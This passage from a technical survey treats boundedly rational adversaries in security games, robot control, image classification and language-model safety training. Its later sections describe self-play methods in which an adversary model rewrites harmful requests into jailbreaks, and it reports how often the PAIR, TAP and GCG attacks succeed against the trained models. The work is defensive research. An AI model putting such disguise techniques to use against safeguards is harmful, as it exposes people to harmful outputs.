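$$x=\frac{4+\beta}{5+2\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the result is the maximin strategy, $x=0.8$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the even split of the SSE. At $\beta=1$ the guard is at the warehouse 71% of the time. If the thief then attacks the warehouse by mistake, the owner loses an extra 0.43 and the thief's payoff is lower by the same amount.

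Pita and colleagues compared MATCH, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, with a logit defence in tests with 363 people. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of 100 new games and significantly worse in 6. It also did significantly better in 8 of the 15 games for which they had re-estimated $\lambda$, but they had picked those games from the ones MATCH had already won.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with experiments on 547 people. The defence based on their weighted sum beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 games and lost in one. Against the intelligence specialists, it led MATCH by 6 games to 3. When the researchers gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned $\beta$, the lead in games against online participants shrank to 5 to 3. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from describing better what attackers value and from tuning, and less from the choice between modelling attackers' mistakes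 and limiting the losses they cause the defender.

*Monotonic Maximin* takes a middle position by assuming that the attacker picks better targets at least as often as worse ones, and preparing for the worst behaviour that fits this assumption. In computer experiments, the resulting defence was significantly more robust against such attackers than MATCH, the SSE or logit defences. It was designed for those attackers, so the result does not show how it would do against people.

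Minimax regret is useful when the defender can list a few types of attacker but does not know which one it faces. The regret of a strategy against a type is the difference between what it earns and what the best strategy for that type would earn. Suppose the thief is either perfectly rational or always attacks the warehouse. If the owner knew the type, the loss could be as low as about 0.5 against the rational thief and 0 against the other. With the guard at the warehouse 80% of the time, the loss is 0.8 against either thief, so the regrets are 0.3 and 0.8. Raising the share to 90% minimizes the larger regret by making both 0.4. The loss to the rational thief rises to 0.9, but regret counts only the part that the owner could have avoided by knowing the type.

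*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) applies this to capture the flag on a graph. A Blue team must find a flag hidden in one of several places, and a Red team that knows the location defends it. The usual solution, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, maximizes Blue's average result under prior probabilities for the flag's position. Red can exploit this by hiding the flag where Blue seldom looks.

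Plain minimax regret ignores the prior, so Blue may spend a lot of effort on very unlikely places. Aggarwal and How therefore restrict how far the probabilities can shift. Any group of places whose total prior probability is at most $\delta$ must stay at or below $\delta$, while the rest can change freely. Blue minimizes its highest average regret over the allowed distributions. For large games, they find a strategy with a version of double oracle that uses deep reinforcement learning to compute the best responses.

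One version of the game lasts 16 moves and has three Blue agents, two Red agents and a flag at the end of one of three corridors. Across these graph games, the new method's strategies had substantially better worst-case results over the possible flag positions than Bayesian Nash equilibrium strategies.

A smaller example with exact payoffs has three types with prior probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%, and the rare type's probability cannot exceed 15%. Averaged over the permitted distributions, the regret-based strategy earned 0.735, compared with 0.696 for a strategy that maximizes the worst-case payoff over the same distributions. In the worst case, the regret-based strategy earned 0.435, compared with 0.627. A designer who needs a guaranteed level of performance should therefore prefer maximizing the worst-case payoff. The regret guarantee also assumes a fixed Red strategy. In these games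 the hidden type is the flag's position, so the experiments do not test uncertainty about the opponent's rationality.

### Typical payoffs when rationality is unequal

Security games have particular payoffs, and their lessons may not generalize. Ichikawa asks what unequal rationality does in a typical zero-sum game, with payoffs drawn at random from a bell curve around zero. The defender leads and tries to keep the loss low, and the attacker responds. Each draws a mixed strategy at random, favouring better ones to a degree set by an inverse temperature $\beta$, which plays a role like that of $\lambda$. If payoffs vary only a little, with variance proportional to $\sigma$, the defender's typical loss in suitably scaled units is

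$$\left(2\beta_{\text{attacker}}-\beta_{\text{defender}}\right)\sigma.$$

When both players are equally rational, the loss is positive, and the defender needs twice the attacker's $\beta$ to bring it to zero. The attacker has this advantage because he responds to the defender's actual strategy and can use all the variation in payoffs. The defender can use only half as much, the variation that remains after averaging over the attacker's possible responses. The formula applies only while both players play almost uniformly.

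In a typical game between perfectly rational players, the one with more available actions does better. If it has only slightly more, its advantage is proportional to the difference. When both players have the same number of actions, the value of the game is near zero and each uses about half of its actions. Ichikawa compared these predictions with exact solutions of random games in which one player had 200 actions, and they agreed closely. The predictions for imperfectly rational players also agreed in a separate comparison.

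The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous. The method calculates averages for whole numbers of copies of the game, then extends the formulas to cases that have no literal meaning, here zero copies of the defender's problem and a negative number of copies of the attacker's. Ichikawa presents the results as conditional on that extension, which nobody has proved valid for these games. The theory also covers only zero-sum games, so it cannot reproduce the tie-breaking effect or the extra damage done by a moderately confused attacker.

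## Training control policies against an adversary of rising rationality

A robot's adversary in training is usually another neural network, so the designer can set its temperature, and change it during training, without having to estimate how rational it is. Reddi and colleagues' method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), starts with an erratic adversary and makes it more rational as the learner improves. QARL modifies robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues that trained a walker against an adversary that pushed it.

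### Forces as the adversary's actions

In RARL, the adversary can push each robot only at a few points. On the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, it outputs six numbers, which give a two-dimensional force on the torso and on each foot. On the hopper it pushes only the foot, and on a pole balanced on a cart it pushes the middle of the pole. The designer picks these points, which can target the robot's known weaknesses, and sets the maximum force. With a maximum of zero, the method is ordinary training, and a higher maximum makes the learner practise on a worse subset of the possible episodes.

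Pinto and colleagues alternated between training the learner and training the adversary for 500 rounds on most robots, and repeated the process from 50 random starting points.

The adversary learned some pushes that are not obvious. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could save the pole by slowing down.

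After training, the researchers froze each learner and trained a new adversary against it. Learners trained with RARL scored higher in this test than ordinarily trained ones and were more robust to changes in torso mass and floor friction.

Garrido-Merchán describes a weakness of RARL's alternating scheme in terms of level-k reasoning. Training against a frozen opponent produces a level-1 policy by construction, and training against that policy produces a level-2 policy. Each turn therefore prepares a player only for its latest opponent, and the scheme can fail even in linear-quadratic systems. The adversary can also use its full force from the first round, when the learner can hardly stand.

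### How QARL cools the adversary

QARL gives the players separate temperatures, $\beta$ for the learner and $\alpha$ for the adversary:

$$\max_\mu\ \min_\nu\ J(\mu,\nu)+\beta\mathcal{H}(\mu)-\alpha\mathcal{H}(\nu).$$

At an infinite $\alpha$, the learner has an ordinary training problem with added noise.

The adversary's pushes vary continuously, so the logit formula would require an integral over every possible push. QARL approximates the formula with soft actor-critic (SAC), in which some networks estimate future reward and another chooses actions. The temperature is an extra input to the adversary's policy, so one adversary can play at many levels of rationality. The learner's policy also receives the adversary's temperature, which Reddi and colleagues say helps it adapt but is not strictly necessary. A deployed robot has no measurement of this temperature, so its operator has to supply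 a value, presumably near zero.

In each round, QARL draws temperatures from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. The adversary trains at these temperatures first, and then the learner does. The distribution has shape $k$ and a fixed rate of 1,000, so its mean is $k/1000$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k}/1000$. Training starts at $k=50$ (a mean temperature of 0.05) and moves toward a target of $k=1$ (a mean of 0.001).

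The paper describes the starting adversary as completely irrational, but that would require an infinite temperature, and the starting temperature is 0.05. On the walker, the adversary outputs four numbers between −1 and 1, and the learner can earn at most 1 point per step. Uniformly random pushes have an entropy of $4\log 2\approx2.8$. Aimed pushes with a little noise, a standard deviation of 0.09 in each number, have an entropy of about −4, since entropy can be negative for continuous actions. At a temperature of 0.05, aiming is worthwhile only if it takes at least $0.05\times6.8\approx0.34$ more points per step from the learner than random pushing does. At 0.001, a gain of 0.007 points is enough. As the temperature falls, the adversary therefore goes from using only the best opportunities to using nearly all of them.

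After each batch of test episodes, QARL updates the distribution by solving

$$\min_k\ \mathrm{KL}(p_k,p_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p_k}[J(\alpha)]\ge\xi,\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_k,p_{\text{old}})\le0.5,$$

where $p_k$ is the gamma distribution with shape $k$ and $J(\alpha)$ is the learner's average return against an adversary at temperature $\alpha$. The objective moves the distribution towards the cold target, but only as far as the learner can still earn the threshold $\xi$. The limit of 0.5 allows a move of about one standard deviation, so the first update can lower $k$ from 50 to about 43. Getting to 1 takes at least 13 updates.

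QARL predicts the return at a new $k$ by reweighting episodes it has already run. If $k$ moves from 50 to 44, an episode at temperature 0.04 gets a weight of about 2.5, and one at 0.05 gets about 0.64.

The threshold $\xi$ is usually low. It is 5 for the hopper and 10 for most other robots, while most of these tasks offer up to 500 points per episode. It therefore stops the adversary from becoming more precise only when the learner is failing almost completely. In one hopper run, the temperature fell while the return was above 5, and rose or stayed level when the return was below 5.

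The low final temperature separates QARL from most self-play. Garrido-Merchán points out that many multi-agent programs use a fixed temperature that nobody ever lowers.

QARL's learner, however, keeps an entropy bonus to the end of training. SAC adjusts $\beta$ to hold the learner's entropy near −1 per action dimension, which corresponds to noise of about 0.09, as in the walker example. QARL therefore targets a slightly noisy learner facing a nearly perfect adversary rather than the exact minimax solution.

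### Results on 15 control tasks

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup and running on two or four legs. Each method trained from 10 random seeds for 200 rounds. The researchers then froze each learner and trained a new adversary against it. In a separate robustness test, they changed properties such as mass and friction and used no adversary. The table gives the average change relative to plain SAC, which trained without an adversary:

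| Training method | Performance | Robustness to changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |

"Performance" appears to mean the score against the new adversary. If so, in the test closest to exploitability, QARL's advantage over a learner trained without an adversary is only 4.2%. Its lead is much larger in tests with changed physics, a result that is useful for robots but does not measure worst-case protection. These figures are averages of relative changes, so a task on which plain SAC scores very little could strongly affect them.

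Every other adversarial method scored lower than plain SAC on performance, whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that RARL helped against a newly trained adversary. Reddi and colleagues attribute the low scores to strong forces that disrupted learning. They had set high force limits to test the methods under intense disturbance. RARL and the Langevin version did especially badly at swinging up a pole with sparse rewards.

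The RARL baseline also differs from the 2017 original in that both players use SAC. Its adversary therefore has an entropy bonus too, with a temperature that starts at 0.005 and adjusts automatically. QARL's adversary starts at ten times that temperature and aims for a fifth of it. The comparison is therefore between two ways of setting the adversary's temperature, neither of which is exact minimax training. Plain SAC gives its learner the same kind of entropy bonus, so that bonus alone does not explain QARL's lead.

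CAT raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. Its adversary, like the one in the Langevin version, acts through the learner's own action space, whereas QARL's pushes the robot at chosen points. This difference makes their results harder to compare with QARL's.

### Limiting force instead of rationality

A designer can also weaken the adversary at first by limiting its force. To test this, Reddi and colleagues created the force curriculum, which uses QARL's gamma distribution and return threshold to raise the maximum force from near zero. CAT uses a simpler schedule, applying no force for the first 40 of 200 rounds and then raising it steadily to full force at round 160.

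The force curriculum is the most informative baseline because it adjusts difficulty the same way QARL does. It lowered both scores, so an easy start and automatic pacing do not by themselves explain QARL's results. The results may differ because a weak adversary aims well but barely moves the robot, while an erratic one can push at full strength in many directions from the start, so the learner meets large disturbances before well-aimed ones. Training a learner throughout against random full-strength pushes would help test this explanation, but the baselines did not include it.

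In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of the path. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. RARL converged to a policy that did not solve the maze. Of the other methods, only the force curriculum reached the goal at the higher wind strengths, and only some of the time.

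Other experiments varied the curriculum itself. On two locomotion tasks, the researchers compared the full method with versions that lower the temperature steadily, adjust a single temperature instead of a distribution, or sample only one temperature per round. On three tasks, they varied the limit on each update. A small limit left the adversary too soft at the end of training, while a large one changed its behaviour too abruptly for the learner to adapt. An intermediate limit gave the best robustness, and one value worked across all tasks.

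*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different cause of instability, which is that a changing adversary makes the learner's estimates of future reward unreliable. It replaces the usual estimate with a combination of estimates from several networks. Early in training, the method treats disagreement between the networks optimistically to encourage exploration, and later it becomes more conservative. The main version is built on QARL, and the paper reports better performance, stability and efficiency than QARL and other baselines over five seeds. This improvement suggests that QARL still leaves some instability in the value estimates. However, the comparison comes from a paper introducing a new method built on QARL, so it is not a neutral test of QARL against RARL.

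### An obstacle that moves on purpose

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) applied the same curriculum to navigation. Reddi and D'Eramo also worked on QARL, so this is an extension by the same group, not an independent replication.

The learner is a simulated Unitree GO1, a four-legged robot with two levels of control. A lower network turns a desired speed and direction into leg movements. An upper network chooses the speed and direction and trains against an obstacle that can move from side to side. The obstacle's temperature falls as the robot improves.

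For the test, the researchers used a new maze containing a highly rational moving obstacle and two static obstacles in random places. They compared four ways of training the robot, with 10 seeds each:

| Obstacle in training | Reported robustness |
|---|---|
| Static | 0.0 |
| Moving at random | 0.0 |
| RARL adversary | 0.13 |
| Adversary of rising rationality | 0.39 |

The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since a success rate of 0.39% would mean that even the best robot almost always failed. Either way, the curriculum scored three times as high as RARL. The zero for random movement is also relevant to the check missing from the earlier study, because it shows that random disturbances alone did not prepare the robot, at least in this task.

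The robot trained with the curriculum also succeeded more often during training than the RARL robot, but each faced its own adversary. A less adversarial obstacle is easier to avoid, so a higher success rate in training is weak evidence of a better robot.

The game isn't exactly zero-sum either. The obstacle earns reward for getting close to the robot, while the robot earns reward for reaching its target and avoiding collisions. An obstacle could therefore do well by following the robot without blocking its path. The minimax guarantee would not apply even if training reached an equilibrium of this game. The method can also handle only one obstacle in front of the robot at a time.

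### False observations

An adversary can also distort the robot's sensor readings instead of disturbing its body. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained learners against this kind of adversary without running separate episodes for the adversary.

Let $s$ be the true state, $\tilde s$ the false reading and $Q(s,a)$ the learner's estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A false reading affects the world only by changing the robot's action. Leaving out the learner's entropy bonus, its value to the learner is

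$$V(s,\tilde s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The learner already estimates $Q$ for its own training, so the adversary can use the same numbers with the sign reversed. Its best softened strategy is the logit formula with a prior,

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\propto\rho(\tilde s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha},$$

where the prior $\rho$ is uniform over small distortions. In this version of the method, a network approximates the formula, and the temperature stays constant at between 2 and 8, depending on the robot.

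In a second version, the adversary chooses either the most harmful reading it can find or a random one. The probability that it chooses the most harmful reading rises from 0 to 1 during training, so this adversary also becomes more rational, though it has no temperature.

Nakanishi and colleagues trained each method from eight seeds on four simulated robots. They took the run with the median result, attacked it in several ways and recorded the lowest average score over 20 episodes:

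| Robot | Plain SAC | Smoothness penalty only | Alternating training | Constant temperature | Rising share of worst readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 3,584 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 2,986 | 3,212 |
| Walker | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 4,981 | 3,442 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 2,757 | 1,487 |

The smoothness penalty discourages the learner from changing its action much when a reading changes slightly. In alternating training, a separate adversary learns from its own episodes, and these extra episodes raised the total number of steps on the four-legged ant from 3 million to 13 million.

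The constant temperature did better on the walker and the ant, while the rising share of worst readings did better on the half-cheetah and the hopper. These mixed results do not show whether training should end with a perfect adversary. The two versions also differ in how they find harmful readings, as well as in their schedules.

Part of the protection comes from the smoothness penalty, which most of the adversarial runs in the table also used. Without it, the constant-temperature score on the ant fell from 2,757 to 74. On the walker, the penalty alone did best.

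The closest test of cooling is a smaller experiment on the ant, in which the learner gathered all its experience under attack. One version kept the temperature at 4, while the other lowered it from 1,000 to 4 over 2.7 million of the 3 million steps. If one reading lowers the robot's score by 8 points more than another, the adversary picks it less than 1% more often at a temperature of 1,000, but 7.4 times as often at 4.

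| Temperature | Poor runs out of 8 | Score without attack | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 throughout | 3 | 6,069 | 2,908 |
| 1,000 falling to 4 | 0 | 6,420 | 3,022 |

Cooling gave stable learning with all eight seeds. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that a strong adversary at the start fills the learner's memory with episodes from before it could walk well. The result is consistent with QARL's reasoning, but the evidence is weak. If both schedules had the same failure rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The gain of 114 points under attack is much smaller than its standard error of about 600 points. Unlike QARL's schedule, this one stops while the adversary is still noticeably soft, so the result supports a gradual start but doesn't show that the temperature should go to zero.

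## Applying the concepts to classifiers and language models

An image classifier's adversary changes pixels instead of pushing joints, and a chatbot's adversary writes prompts. In both cases the attack is the learner's input, so the learner sees it before answering and can respond to each attack separately. It has to compromise only when two attacks look the same but require different responses.

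### Training a classifier on altered images

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training for classifiers its standard form:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_w$ is a classifier with weights $w$, $x$ is an image whose correct label is $y$, and $\delta$ is an alteration that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The loss $\ell$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the learner now minimizes the loss and the adversary maximizes it.

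Nobody can find the most harmful alteration exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with a step-by-step search. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls any pixel that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using seven steps per image. Their larger network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 50.0% of those altered by a seven-step attack and 45.8% of those altered by a twenty-step attack.

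An adversary limited to seven gradient steps is boundedly rational, but its mistakes differ from those of a logit adversary. Suppose an image can be altered only by changing a single number between −1 and 1, which is 0 for the unaltered image. The loss is 0 at −0.2 and rises linearly to 4 at −1 and to 1.2 at 1. A gradient search that starts from the unaltered image always moves right and ends at a loss of 1.2. If it starts from a random point, it reaches the loss of 4 at the left end 40% of the time.

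A logit adversary at temperature 1 picks an alteration on the left slope 82% of the time. If the loss at the left end doubles to 8, that probability rises to 99%, because the logit adversary favors alterations that do more damage. The gradient search still goes left 40% of the time, since its direction depends on where it starts and which way the surface slopes.

The exploitability bounds for QRE therefore don't apply to this adversary. A logit formula with the right prior could reproduce its choices for one network, but the prior would have to change whenever the network's weights did. For the search that starts at 0, the prior on the left slope would be zero, so there would be no bound.

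The learner can also lower its training loss by making the search fail. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes this happening with one-step attacks, where accuracy against a longer search can suddenly drop to zero during training. More steps and several random starts make such failures less likely. In the example, all ten random starts miss the left end 0.6% of the time.

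### When a classifier has to randomize

Suppose a classifier has to recognize three equally common images, of a cat, a dog and a fox. The adversary can blur any two of them into the same picture, so the cat can become a cat–dog blur or a cat–fox blur, and likewise for the others. A deterministic classifier gives each blur one label. To protect the cat, it has to label both of the cat's blurs "cat". The adversary can then use those blurs to make it mislabel the dog and the fox, so the classifier can protect at most one image in three.

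If the adversary commits first to one blur for each image, at most two images can share a blur, so the classifier can always get two out of three right. Committing second instead of first therefore raises the classifier's accuracy from 1/3 to 2/3, which rules out an equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

Randomizing closes the gap. If the classifier labels each blur with one of its two possible names at random, it is right half the time whatever the adversary does. If the adversary picks each image's blur by tossing a coin, no classifier can be right more than half the time. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, whereas the classifier could guarantee only 1/3 without randomizing.

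This gain requires images of different classes to be close enough that the adversary can turn them into the same picture. If they never are, a flexible enough deterministic classifier could label every altered image correctly. The gain also shrinks if the adversary can try repeatedly. If the classifier draws a new label each time, an adversary that submits the same blur five times gets at least one wrong answer 97% of the time.

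### Objectives between average and worst case

Training for the worst alteration usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues therefore ask the learner to keep its loss low for all but a chosen fraction of random alterations. They train on a stricter quantity that is easier to optimize, the average loss over the worst fraction. In the one-number example, the different objectives give:

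| What the learner tries to lower | Loss |
|---|---|
| Average over random alterations | 1.16 |
| Loss found by a gradient search from the unaltered image | 1.20 |
| Highest loss after leaving out the worst 10% | 3.00 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 3.50 |
| Worst case | 4.00 |

A tolerance of 10% makes sense for camera noise, which hits the bad region only by chance. But an adversary that searches will look for the alterations the learner was allowed to ignore. The gradient search is meant to estimate the worst case, but in this example its result is close to the plain average.

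The loss function causes a separate problem. The learner tries to prevent classification errors and the adversary tries to cause them, but errors have no useful gradient, so both players use the loss as a substitute. This is safe for the learner, since a low enough loss rules out an error, but a high loss doesn't guarantee the adversary an error. Suppose one alteration gives the correct label a probability of 40% and two wrong labels 30% each, while another gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 50%. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error.

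*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives the players different objectives. The adversary maximizes how far the highest-scoring wrong label scores above the correct one, while the learner still minimizes the ordinary loss. The resulting classifiers were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images gets worse late in training.

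Larger networks and more data have improved the results considerably. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel value by the usual maximum of 8 on a 0–255 scale. They predicted that further scaling would level off at around 90%, roughly where human accuracy on such images also levels off.

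### A chatbot that answers its own attacks

In the language-model version of the game, the adversary receives a request, called a seed, and rewrites it. The learner sees only the rewritten prompt and responds, and a third model judges the result. Some seeds are harmful, and the adversary tries to disguise them so that the learner complies. Others are harmless, and the adversary tries to make them look suspicious so that the learner refuses. Without harmless seeds, the learner could win by refusing everything.

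In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one network to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. In each role, the network reasons privately before it writes, and it learns from both sides of each exchange.

They also prove that the learner responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium if an unsafe response earns it −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal is always safe. If some prompt got an unsafe response at equilibrium, the adversary could send that prompt every time, so the learner's payoff would have to be −1. But the learner could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

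This is the minimax guarantee again, and the value of the game is at least zero because the model can always refuse. The guarantee covers even prompts that the adversary never sends at equilibrium, because the adversary could send them. However, the proof assumes that the model's response to each prompt is fixed, and language models usually sample their responses at random.

When responses are random, the theorem limits only the average, so the learner can still give harmful answers to some prompts at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are two prompts. The best response to the first is a refusal, worth 0, and the best response to the second is a helpful answer, worth 1. The learner always refuses the first. It answers the second helpfully half the time and harmfully the other half, for an average of 0. The adversary always sends the first prompt. This is a Nash equilibrium because the adversary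 would gain nothing by switching prompts, and the learner would gain nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives.

More generally, let $v$ be the value of the game and $s$ the average reward for the learner's safe responses to some prompt. The guarantee then allows a harmful share of up to

$$\frac{s-v}{1+s}.$$

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards differ from those in the theorem, and they happen to remove this gap. The learner gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both amounts are 1, the totals are:

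| Response | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

A harmful answer to a prompt judged harmless now scores 0, so a score of 0 or more no longer means that a response is safe. But the best response to every prompt scores 2, so the value of the game is 2. If the learner sometimes gave a worse response to any prompt, even one the adversary never sends, it would average less than 2 on that prompt, and the adversary would gain by sending it. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the learner therefore always gives the best response, as long as the judge is right.

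The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Training adds rewards for correct formatting and for staying faithful to the seed, and they interpret these rewards as limits on what the players may do. Under that interpretation, the guarantee covers only adversaries that respect those limits.

### Requiring the best response to every prompt

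Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees safety only on average. They instead use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter solution that requires the learner to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts that never arrive. If every prompt has some safe response worth at least 0, then every response the learner gives is safe. This is because a response worth less than the best available one would lower the learner's average, so a learner playing optimally never gives it.

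In the example with two prompts, this rules out the harmful answers to the second prompt. But that result follows almost entirely from the stricter definition, and the proof doesn't use the adversary. The adversary matters only in training, where it determines which prompts the learner trains on. The learner gets no direct training on prompts the adversary never sends.

The conclusion also can't be reached exactly if the network samples from its full output distribution, because every possible text then has some probability. Training can make harmful responses very rare but can't eliminate them.

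MAGIC uses separate networks for the two players. The adversary first trains on examples of 20 rewriting styles, because an ordinary chatbot often refuses to write attacks. The players then take turns training, each against a frozen opponent, as in the robot experiments of Pinto and colleagues. Wen and colleagues tested adversaries and learners from different stages of training against each other. They found that the adversary improved early on, the learner then caught up, and the results stabilized.

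### A penalty that makes both players soft

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the adversary earned whatever the learner lost, it could succeed by making the learner produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the adversary earns a reward when the learner complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This keeps the attacks relevant, but the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

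AdvGame also penalizes each player for moving away from a reference model, which is the network it started from. Write $s$ for the seed, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. The learner plays $\mu$ and the adversary plays $\nu$. Each maximizes its reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from its reference. The solutions are

$$\mu(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \mu_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_L/\beta},\qquad \nu(x\mid s)\ \propto\ \nu_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,e^{\bar R_A/\beta},$$

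where $R_L$ is the learner's reward and $\bar R_A$ is the adversary's average reward for a prompt, given how the learner responds. Both are logit responses with the reference model as the prior and $\beta$ as the temperature. AdvGame's target is therefore a QRE centred on two existing language models instead of on uniform play. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use KL penalties as well, so their learners also aim at soft responses, and neither theorem describes them exactly.

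The adversary's formula shows what happens to rare attacks. AdvGame's judge compares two attacks at a time, and the method takes the difference in reward to be the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one to the other. If the judge prefers a rare attack to an ordinary one with probability $P$, the penalized adversary multiplies their reference odds by

$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

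Paulus and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. For an attack that the reference model would write once in a million tries, this gives:

| How often the judge prefers the rare attack | Multiplier | Its share of the adversary's play |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 0.006% |
| 75% | 59,000 | 5.6% |
| 99% | $9\times10^{19}$ | almost 100% |

A clearly better attack can therefore overcome a very low prior, but not an arbitrarily low one. A string of 100 tokens that each have a 10% chance under the reference model has a prior of $10^{-100}$, and even the multiplier in the last row leaves it at practically zero. The penalty keeps the adversary close to readable language by design, since AdvGame aims to defend against attacks that people can read.

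Training limits the adversary more tightly than the formula does, because the adversary can't learn from an attack it has never written. An AdvGame run has at most 1,000 steps, with 32 seeds per step and two attacks per seed, so the adversary writes at most 64,000 attacks. While it stays close to its reference, an attack that the reference writes one time in a million has only about a 6% chance of appearing during the run.

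The learner's formula doesn't contain $\nu$, so in theory its response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the prompt arrives. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 60% of the time, and a safe answer gets 1 more unit of reward than a harmful one. At $\beta=0.1$, the learner gives the harmful answer only 0.007% of the time. Harmless attacks don't affect the response to a dangerous one here, because the learner's response is conditioned on the prompt.

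In practice, rarity matters partly because the same weights produce every response and adjust only to prompts that appear in training. It also matters because the learner can't see the seed. If a harmful and a harmless seed can lead to the same prompt, the best response depends on how often each does so, and therefore on the adversary. The learner then has to compromise, as with the blurred animals. The proof that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium avoids this problem by letting the learner's ideal response depend on the seed.

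### Does it help to train the adversary?

All three studies compared a learner trained against an adversary that was also learning with a learner trained on fixed attacks or against a fixed adversary. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the training seeds, so the learner has met these kinds of request before, though not these disguises.

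| Method and learner | Fixed attacks or adversary | Learning adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Training the adversary helped in two of the studies. In MAGIC, it raised the share of harmful answers, but it also raised the share of disguised harmless requests that the learner answered, from 91.6% to 96.8%. The full method therefore balanced safety and helpfulness better, though it was not the safest version.

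In Self-RedTeam, an adversary trained against a fixed learner came to use one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30%. A learner trained on fixed attacks soon scored almost perfectly against them but did worse on new ones, so its smooth training curve was misleading.

In AdvGame, other design choices mattered more than the learning adversary. The players generate their training examples with a running average of their past weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Removing this average raised the share of harmful answers from 8.5% to 49.5%, and scoring responses one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs raised it to 30.8%. A version that used a more common training algorithm with direct scores fluctuated strongly and ended at 22.3%. These results fit the pattern in small games, where steady training depended heavily on the update rule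 and not only on the choice of equilibrium.

### Attacks from outside the training game

A harder test is to run an attack program against the finished learner. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise readable prompts, while GCG uses the learner's gradients to search for strings that are often unreadable. Two of the studies ran all three on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with learners based on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded:

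| Study | Learner | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| AdvGame | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| MAGIC | Original model | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC | Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| MAGIC | MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

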